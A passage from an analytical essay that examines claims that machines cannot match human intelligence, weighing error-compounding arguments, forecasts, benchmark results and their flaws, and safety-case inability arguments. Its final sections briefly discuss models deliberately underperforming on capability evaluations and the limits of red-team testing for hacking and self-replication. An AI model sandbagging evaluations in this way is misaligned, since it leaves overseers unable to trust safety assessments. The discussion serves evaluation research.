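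The argument still holds in a narrower form, because some knowledge is missing from the data that machines learn from. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse because of a smell or a change in the skin. If nobody writes these signs down, a model that has only the hospital's records can't learn to recognize them. Someone could give the machine better sensors, though these might be too expensive, so the obstacle is practical and differs from one job to another.

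Denning doesn't offer his argument as a reason to relax. He thinks networks of machines well below human level could cause severe harm, and that they are a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's argument from accumulating error, which he has made in lectures, starts from the fact that a language model writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose that each step has a chance e of taking the answer somewhere wrong. The chance that an answer of n steps is correct is then

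(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>.

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 steps has a 37% chance of being correct. With 1,000 steps the chance falls to 0.004%, or about one in 23,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula limits machines in general only if e can't get much smaller. If e were one in 10,000, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error would be 90%. For an answer of any length, some error rate is low enough, and the argument includes no reason why engineers couldn't reach it.

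The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that a mistake is equally likely at every step of every answer. Suppose instead that a model misunderstands one question in ten and gets 10% of the steps wrong on those questions, but makes no mistakes on the others. Its average error rate is still 1%, yet it gets 90% of its 1,000-step answers right.

The last assumption is that nobody can correct an error. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, but checks each step and redoes those where it finds a mistake. If the check catches 90% of mistakes, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps with no mistake left rises from one in 23,000 to about 36%. If it catches 99%, the chance is about 90%.

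If errors could not be corrected, the argument would also rule out much human work. Few people could write a thousand lines of computer code without a mistake, but programmers test their code and fix it. LeCun could answer that people notice their mistakes, while a language model carries on from whatever it has already written. That fairly describes a model that writes an answer straight through, but a reasoning model can go back over its steps and reject one, and an agent can run its code to see whether it works. Experiments are needed to find out how often they catch their mistakes.

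The philosopher Toby Ord found some evidence on this in METR's results for 170 tasks, mostly in software, which METR had ranked by how long they took people. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate would then halve each time the task got longer by a fixed amount. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

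The model fitted fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a half-life of 59 minutes, so it should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks have many parts that must all go right, and that the agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes. This is close to what LeCun assumes.

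People did better on long tasks than the model predicted. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give them about 6% at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought they might be better at correcting mistakes. He also pointed out that the figures mixed people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate.

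In February 2026 he withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general formula to the data, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5<sup>x</sup>, where x = (t/h)<sup>k</sup>.

Here h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is less than 1, it falls as the task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what this means if h is one hour.

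| Failure rate | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 84% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | 74% | 50% | 9% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 66% | 50% | 22% |

On an eight-hour task, the AI agent is over twenty times as likely to succeed as a constant failure rate would imply. This could be because agents correct their mistakes, but it doesn't prove that they do, since the average failure rate would also fall over time if the agents still working after several hours had easier tasks. Either way, real agents don't fit LeCun's formula with a single fixed error rate e.

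The new formula gives agents lower reliability on short tasks. With a constant failure rate and an h of one hour, an agent would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds, but if k is 0.6, the limit is about three seconds. Ord warns that another formula, which fits the data slightly better, puts the 99% limit about twenty times higher than Hamilton's does, so nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability. A sceptic therefore has a reasonable case that today's agents are too unreliable for much useful work, but that case doesn't extend to future agents.

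### Multiplying ten probabilities

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) also reach their conclusion by multiplication, but they multiply the probabilities of ten events. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that is already in use on a large scale. All ten events must happen by 2043, and they estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones happen.

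| What must happen | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
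| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to put in their own figures. The third, 16%, is the obvious one to change because it depends heavily on how much computing a brain does. They put this at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's estimate of what would probably be enough. A reader who prefers Carlsmith's estimate might raise the 16% to 80%, which would make the final answer 2%. If she also thinks that learning speed is no obstacle, and raises the 40% to 100%, she gets 5%, which is more than twelve times the original figure but still low.

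The estimate is hard to raise because it is the product of ten factors. Even if each were 90%, the product would be only 35%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes the standard example, the statistician Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and multiplied. By late March, Trump had got through four stages and his chance of the nomination on prediction markets was 75%, while Silver's figures for the remaining two stages implied at most 25%.

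Multiplying the probabilities of several stages correctly gives the probability that all of them happen, if each figure assumes that the earlier ones have happened. But people find it hard to imagine how different the world would be if those stages had happened. If Trump survived four stages, for example, he would clearly be a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. People also overlook routes to the same result that skip some stages, and they tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who recommends never reasoning this way.

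Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss the objection at length and deny that it applies to them. They say their steps are general enough to cover any kind of algorithm, and their figures take the earlier steps into account. For example, they would give a much lower chance of massive growth in chip production if nobody had invented AGI. They also run the same calculation for 2100 and get 41%, which shows that the method doesn't always produce a tiny number.

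This is a good answer to the charge that they rigged the method, but it doesn't show that their figures for 2043 are right. Much of the risk they assign to war comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If chip production had already grown massively, as the fifth step requires, much of it would probably be outside Taiwan.

The list is also lopsided, since five of its steps are things that could slow progress and none is an unexpected event that could speed it up. On their figures, the first five steps have about a 1% chance of all happening. If something drastic, such as a race between governments, had a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043 in the other 99% of cases, the total would rise from 0.4% to over 5%. They could reply that their estimates for the first five steps already allow for such events, but that is hard to tell from the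 figures.

Even if their answer is exactly right, it is only a forecast about whether AI will meet a very demanding standard by a certain date. They say that AGI is possible and likely, and that its dangers are worth worrying about now. They wouldn't count an AI as transformative if it were as intelligent as a person and wrote well-cited scientific papers but took enormous computing power to run. Such an AI would still come close to refuting most claims that human-level AI is impossible. Anyone who cites "less than 1%" in support of such a claim has therefore misread them.

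### How the 2023 essay contest treated such cases

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays that might change the foundation's mind about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. The judges' own estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument for 0.4% was the sort of challenge the foundation had requested.

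It didn't win. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries and six prizes worth $225,000 in total. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not expecting advanced AI in the next thirty years. A second-place prize went to David Wheaton, who estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would by default deceive its developers about its aims. The judges were evidently willing to reward sceptical conclusions, even very confident ones.

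The foundation gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It didn't publish its reasons for passing over the other 129 entries, so the result isn't evidence that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were wrong. A prize isn't evidence that an argument is sound, either. Schukraft writes that the judges sometimes liked an entry for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel might reasonably have chosen different winners.

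### What makes an informal case convincing

A good informal case usually has several separate lines of evidence. Doctors became sure that smoking causes lung cancer because surveys of patients, long-term studies of smokers and experiments on animals all supported that conclusion, and a flaw in one would not have undermined the others. Denning's argument depends on one premise about how machines acquire knowledge, and LeCun's depends on errors being impossible to correct. Either argument would lose most of its support if its premise were false.

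An informal case is also easier to judge if the author breaks the problem into parts and puts a number on each, because critics can then see which number matters. Armstrong and colleagues report that experts are often better at building a simple model than at making predictions themselves. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deserve credit for breaking their estimate into ten figures, since a reader who rejects their answer can say which one she would change. Their answer would be more convincing if it depended less on the figure for computing costs.

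Readers can also check whether they are judging the author instead of the argument. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that someone else wrote the argument, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and seeing whether it then seems much stronger or weaker.

Ord stated his half-life model exactly enough to make clear what would count against it, and Hamilton could test it against a more general model. Nine months after publishing his model, Ord announced that it was probably wrong.

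## Testing the claim against what machines do

Most claims that machines will never do something are vaguer than Ord's half-life model, so someone has to derive a prediction from such a claim before any result can count for or against it.

### How to set up a fair test

Suppose a theory implies that a machine can't learn how physical objects behave from text alone. A tester needs a task that would be impossible if the theory were true, not just one that current machines do badly. One such task is predicting what happens to a glass when someone tilts the tray under it, since a machine that knew nothing about objects could only guess. The theory must also apply to the machine being tested. Many current models learn from images as well as text, so their success wouldn't be evidence against this theory.

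The tester then writes new questions, because the answers to old ones may be in the machine's training data, and decides how to score them before running the test. If there are 100 questions with two possible answers each, someone who guesses will get 65 or more right less than once in 500 tries. A score of 65 is therefore good evidence that the machine is doing better than guessing. But people might score 95, so showing that the machine matches them requires giving them the same test.

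The theory's supporters should also say before the test what result would count against it. If they would dismiss a score of 95 as a trick of word statistics, their theory makes no prediction about the test, so a score of 50 can't support it. Guerzhoy warns that a theory with too much nuance can become too flexible to refute, even if its implications are wrong.

### How earlier predictions turned out

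Dreyfus was more careful about chess than people suggest when they cite his views as a failed prediction, as they often do. In his 1965 paper he attacked a forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He reported that their own program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner, and that no program yet played even amateur chess. In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and lost. His opponents were delighted, but Dreyfus answered, correctly, that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said that a computer couldn't beat him.

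Dreyfus's theory held up less well than his exact wording. He held that good players see at once which part of the board matters, and that a program searching through possible moves would have too many to examine. In 1997, thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted, a computer beat the world champion when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov by examining some 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play, but a machine didn't have to play that way to win.

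Bender and Koller's prediction that no model trained only on text could complete "Three plus five equals" failed much faster. OpenAI published its results for GPT-3 in May 2020, some weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right in OpenAI's test, and about 80% of three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. It got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right, which suggests that it hadn't fully learned the method for adding, but the prediction was about adding single digits.

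In an interview in early 2022, LeCun described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he believed that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, people were posting correct answers from ChatGPT, whose first version learned only from text. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it was a single question and LeCun had given the answer in public. A proper test would vary the situation, with a ball on the table, a heavy box on ice, or a tablecloth pulled away quickly. If a text-only model can handle those as well, the knowledge must have been in the text.

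Sceptics sometimes predict that machines will succeed at a task rather than fail. Noam Chomsky has argued that language models tell us nothing about human language because they would learn an impossible language as easily as a real one. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024, in a study that Guerzhoy cites as similar in spirit to his own work. They trained small models on English and on altered versions of it that no human community would speak, including one that puts a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily. This result counts against Chomsky's argument, at least for models of this kind, and the researchers could test the argument only because he had made a definite prediction.

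### Apple's puzzles

The Apple experiment that Sikka and Sikka cited, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, had a better design than most such tests. The researchers chose four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, that they could make harder a step at a time. A program checked every move, so nobody had to judge the answers. Reasoning models did well on puzzles of medium difficulty, but their accuracy collapsed on harder ones. By ten discs they almost never solved the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles neared the difficulty where accuracy collapsed, the models also began to use fewer tokens on them, though they had plenty left. Giving the models the solution method didn't help.

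Alex Lawsen published a reply within days, listing an AI model as his co-author. He argued that the models had run out of room to write down all the moves, and reported that they wrote a program to print the moves for fifteen discs when he asked for one. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. There is no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, but the Apple team had counted the models' failure to find one as a failure of reasoning.

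Lawsen is right about the impossible puzzles, but the limit on output length explains fewer of the models' failures than he thought. The Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, or some 10,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, and the models could write 64,000. They also failed at river crossings with three pairs, which take only eleven moves. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

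So the models of early 2025 were weak at carrying out long procedures without mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith go further and cite the study as evidence that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training material. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor example of that, since its solution appears in many textbooks and web pages. The study also didn't compare the models with people, few of whom could write out 1,023 moves by hand without a mistake.

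### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to a test of unfamiliar situations. The games have no instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. The foundation keeps the games in the main test set unpublished. Tests with about 500 members of the public showed that people can solve all of them. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored below 1%.

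In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write about earlier moves. OpenAI's features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

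The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This exaggerates the progress, because the 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that two settings tripled Sol's score.

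The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models. But a claim that no machine can learn an unfamiliar game covers the model together with any memory its makers attach to it, so the higher score is the relevant evidence against that claim. People who played the games also remembered what they had been thinking a minute before. The difference between the scores also shows that a low score doesn't prove inability, because the harness may be the cause.

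### Unsolved mathematics

Mathematics, unlike most subjects, can supply test problems whose answers nobody knows. OpenAI says that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best model had scored about 5%. But those problems have known answers, and OpenAI helped to pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so a sceptic can fairly ask whether they were all new to the model.

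That objection doesn't apply to the later benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which has 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. All were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program then verifies that the proof is valid and proves exactly the statement the model was given.

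Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems, and Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. A low score on this test doesn't put a machine below the human level, because people had tried each problem and none had solved it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or machines had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October, though not all under these rules. It adds that no model Epoch AI had tested had a published training cutoff later than June, before any of the solutions existed.

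Bloom had reason to be strict, because in 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, and that "open" on Bloom's website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The claims include a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports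 that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model.

Most of this work is still unverified. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions stated the original problems correctly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and repaired fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*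 (2026) also reports his complaint that OpenAI hasn't published the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. That list would be especially useful to sceptics, because it might show whether the failures share a feature that a theory had predicted.

A Lean proof establishes a result only if the code matches the problem. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI's explanation is that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

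The best-checked of the later results concerns Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had proved the theory mathematically sound, which is half of another famous problem. Five outside physicists compared the roughly one million lines of Lean code with the problem and accepted the proof on 10 November. However, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language. The proof builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

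Two other claims bear on the arguments from intractability. The first, also from 26 October, is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slow any algorithm for certain problems must be. If it is correct, experts were wrong about a standard assumption, but P would not necessarily equal NP, because the problems could still take far too long to solve. The second claim instead supports the view that some problems are intractable. On 23 November OpenAI and the AI company Anthropic published separate proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P differs from NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that three independent programs had checked Anthropic's proof but that no full human review was on record, and that the result doesn't imply P ≠ NP.

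These results matter most for Penrose's theory, because he expects computers to fall short in mathematical understanding. If even a modest share of the machine-checked results are what OpenAI says they are, computers can do original work in the subject where he most expected them to fail. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls earlier results of this kind an "existence proof", which seems right as a description of what they show about performance. Penrose could reply that the models search without understanding, or that they recombine what people have already worked out. The second reply has some support, since Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them, although human mathematicians also build on each other's ideas.

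### Landgrebe and Smith on benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith reply that high scores prove much less than people think, and they have good evidence. One problem is contamination, where test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a test and can work out half of the rest. It will score 70%, although its real ability is 50%. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and some commercial models could supply it. This is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in all circumstances.

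Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems from GitHub. A model has to fix each fault, and the project's own tests check whether the fix works. Companies usually quoted scores on a subset called SWE-bench Verified, where the best models solved about 80% of the problems. OpenAI stopped using this subset in February 2026. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

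Of these two faults, contamination makes models look better than they are, while a test that rejects correct answers makes them look worse. At least 82 of the subset's 500 problems were flawed, so a perfect programmer who failed all of them would have scored at most about 84%. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the benchmark was a bad measure, but they can't conclude from the flawed tests that it overstated what the models could do.

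They also cite SWE-bench Pro, a harder set designed to limit contamination, on which leading models scored only about 23% at its release in 2025. They admit that part of the drop reflects harder tasks, but they don't mention that OpenAI later reported a score of 80.3%. OpenAI also reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% either can pass many of the broken tasks or has learned something about the tests. This makes the later score hard to interpret, but the original 23% was not evidence of a permanent limit.

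They also criticize tests that rely on opinion. Models that grade other models tend to give higher scores to longer answers, and citations and formatting also raise the scores. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. The highest of twenty noisy scores will usually be too high, even if all twenty versions are equally good.

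Landgrebe and Smith see Goodhart's law behind all of this. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once governments used them for control. The law is now usually stated more generally, as the claim that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. AI companies compete on benchmark scores, so they have a strong reason to raise the scores whether or not the ability improves. This is a good reason to discount any old, famous benchmark, but it doesn't show that the ability is missing, just as practising only the route of a driving test doesn't show that a learner can't drive.

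### A test for their prediction

Unlike most defenders of impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith make a prediction. They say machines will fail tests that use non-ergodic data if testers keep the data out of training, renew it continually and prevent companies from optimising for it. They argue that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material.

Taken literally, the last part is already false. Astra produced two proofs that nobody had found by August 2026, and its training ended before then, so they weren't in its training material. The ARC-AGI-3 games were also unfamiliar. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a mathematical proof and a small game with fixed rules are what they call logic systems, and that their theory is about complex systems. ARC Prize says that its games are closed and deterministic and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.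 That answer would be fair, but it would limit the prediction to a narrower range of tasks than they stated, and they would need to say which tasks.

The tasks would probably have to come from ordinary work with people. Each month, testers could collect cases that arose after the models' training ended, such as a dispute between a landlord and a tenant under a law that had just come into force, or a negotiation with a live opponent who can change her mind. They would use each case only once. Experienced professionals would handle the same cases with the same information and tools. Where possible, the outcome would decide the score. Otherwise, judges who didn't know which answers came from machines would decide it. If the theory is right, machines should keep scoring below the professionals, however the models change. If machines matched the professionals for, say, two years across many kinds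 of work, it would be hard to maintain that they can't cope with new situations. Landgrebe and Smith would have to accept the list of tasks before the first result came in, since otherwise they could dismiss any test that machines passed by saying the companies must have optimised for it.

### Refining a definition and moving it

Neither outcome of such a test would settle the universal claim, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge. They call that claim "modal and universal" and say that the faults in benchmarks don't vindicate it. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) that the best model on a test of factual recall and made-up answers scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Such a failure shows only a weakness of the models of late 2026. A success refutes any theory that ruled it out, but it doesn't show that a machine can do everything else that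 people do.

When a machine succeeds at a task, critics often say that the task never required intelligence. They may be right. People once thought that only a deep thinker could play master-level chess, and after Deep Blue proved them wrong, it was reasonable to stop treating chess as the measure of intelligence. But anyone who had argued that machines lacked what it takes to play chess also had to give up that argument, and couldn't simply apply it to another game.

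A change of definition is more likely to be an honest refinement if the critic announced it before the result and specified what a machine would now have to do, and if people would still pass. Bender and Koller allowed in advance that a model trained on more than plain text, such as pictures or computer code with its expected outputs, might learn meaning, so they wouldn't be changing their definition if they later accepted such a model. Someone who first said that no machine could prove a new theorem, and now says that it must do so without using anyone else's ideas, has set a standard that no mathematician would meet.

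ARC Prize set a useful example. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and when Astra came close to one, it repeated that it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. It also reported that one of its own predictions had failed. It had expected machines to need many more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game, even when they eventually solved it, but Astra, using OpenAI's harness, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels.

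## Showing that one particular system lacks a dangerous capability

Before releasing a new model, a company needs to know whether the model could do certain harmful things, such as helping an amateur break into a power station's computers. This is a much narrower question than whether any machine could ever match people, and developers and governments already have to answer it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The simplest is an inability argument, which aims to show that the system couldn't cause one even if somebody removed every restriction on it. A model that knows how to make a weapon but refuses to explain it would fail this standard.

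### From a feared outcome to a test

The argument usually goes like this:

1. The developers name the harm they are worried about.
2. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the ways that users or the model itself could bring it about, and what each would require.
3. For these requirements the team chooses safer and easier stand-ins, called proxy tasks. Anything capable of the real thing should be able to do the proxy task.
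4. Testers do all they can to get the model to succeed at the proxy tasks, including training it for them.
5. If it still fails, they infer that it can't do the real thing either.

Proxy tasks are necessary because nobody can safely test whether a model would help terrorists build a biological weapon. Another fear is that a model could support itself on the internet by earning money and making copies of itself. To test for this, Clymer and colleagues suggest checking whether the model can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, because a model that can't do that presumably can't run a business.

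In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking capabilities. They describe scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no expertise in security uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They recommend testing the model on the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

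The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The model fails the safety standard if it raises a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. To work out which score counts as failing, testers need to measure how non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only internet search.

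### Where the inferences can break

Failing a proxy task shows that a model can't cause the real harm only if anything able to cause the harm could also do the proxy task. This assumption is false if a model can cause the harm without doing the proxy task. A model might be unable to open a Mechanical Turk account because it can't solve a picture puzzle, but still earn money by writing software for someone who has an account. People can also do the parts that a model can't. A model that can find flaws in software but can't exploit them may be harmless on its own but very useful to a hacker.

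For this reason, Goemans and colleagues consider both tests of the model alone and experiments in which people attempt the tasks with its help. These experiments are expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. Testers may also be tempted to choose tasks that the model does badly, since their employer wants to release it.

The list of scenarios may be incomplete as well. Goemans and colleagues admit that new kinds of cyberattack may be impossible to foresee, so for these they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. This is sensible, but it means part of their case doesn't depend on the model lacking the capability. They also acknowledge that the damage might happen too fast for anyone to respond, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

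A system's failure on a test is weak evidence of inability if the testers made little effort to bring out its best performance. This effort is called elicitation. Strong elicitation includes trying many prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task. It also includes scaffolding, software that lets a model work through a task in repeated steps. Goemans and colleagues propose that testers continue until no accidental failures remain and further work brings little improvement.

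Clymer and colleagues consider fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best available evidence. If a model still can't do a task after training on many demonstrations of it, it probably lacks the ability. But there may have been too few demonstrations, the training may have gone wrong, or the model might be able to do the task by a method nobody demonstrated. An attacker may also have better examples than the testers, as a government would if it had a private collection of software flaws to train on. A model might also underperform on purpose, although METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped testers conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to have done so.

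Even after excellent testing, the system can change. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that can't help make a biological weapon until it has trained on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. If the developer has published the model, anyone can train it further, and the developer can't take it back. New scaffolding can also make an old model more capable without any training, much as a different harness raised Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

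Testers usually look for a margin of safety. They give the model easier versions of the dangerous task to see how far it is from being able to do the real one. If it can't find a flaw in a twenty-line program even when told which line to look at, better tools probably won't enable it to hack a bank. The margin is much smaller if it can find flaws in real software but can't quite turn them into attacks.

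### What thirty failures show

Suppose a model attempts a proxy task 30 times and fails every time. Its success rate could still be above zero. If the chance of success on each independent attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

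p ≈ 3/n.

Thirty failures out of 30 are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%. A model with a higher rate would fail every attempt less than about 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 10%.

A low success rate may not be reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. The last column of the table gives the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts if the true rate equals the upper bound.

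| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | about 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10% |

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the 30 attempts were three at each of ten tasks, and the model either always solves a given task or never does. The repetitions then add no information, so the testers have only ten results, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can do is 26%.

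A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the same model with the same kind of task, prompts, tools and time. A model might never succeed within an hour but succeed half the time in ten hours. After 3,000 one-hour failures, testers could correctly calculate an upper bound of 0.1% on its one-hour success rate, but an attacker who let it run overnight would have a far better chance. Running another 3,000 one-hour attempts wouldn't reveal the problem. To deal with it, testers have to vary the conditions and have good reasons to think that the remaining differences don't matter.

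### The threshold decisions of 2026

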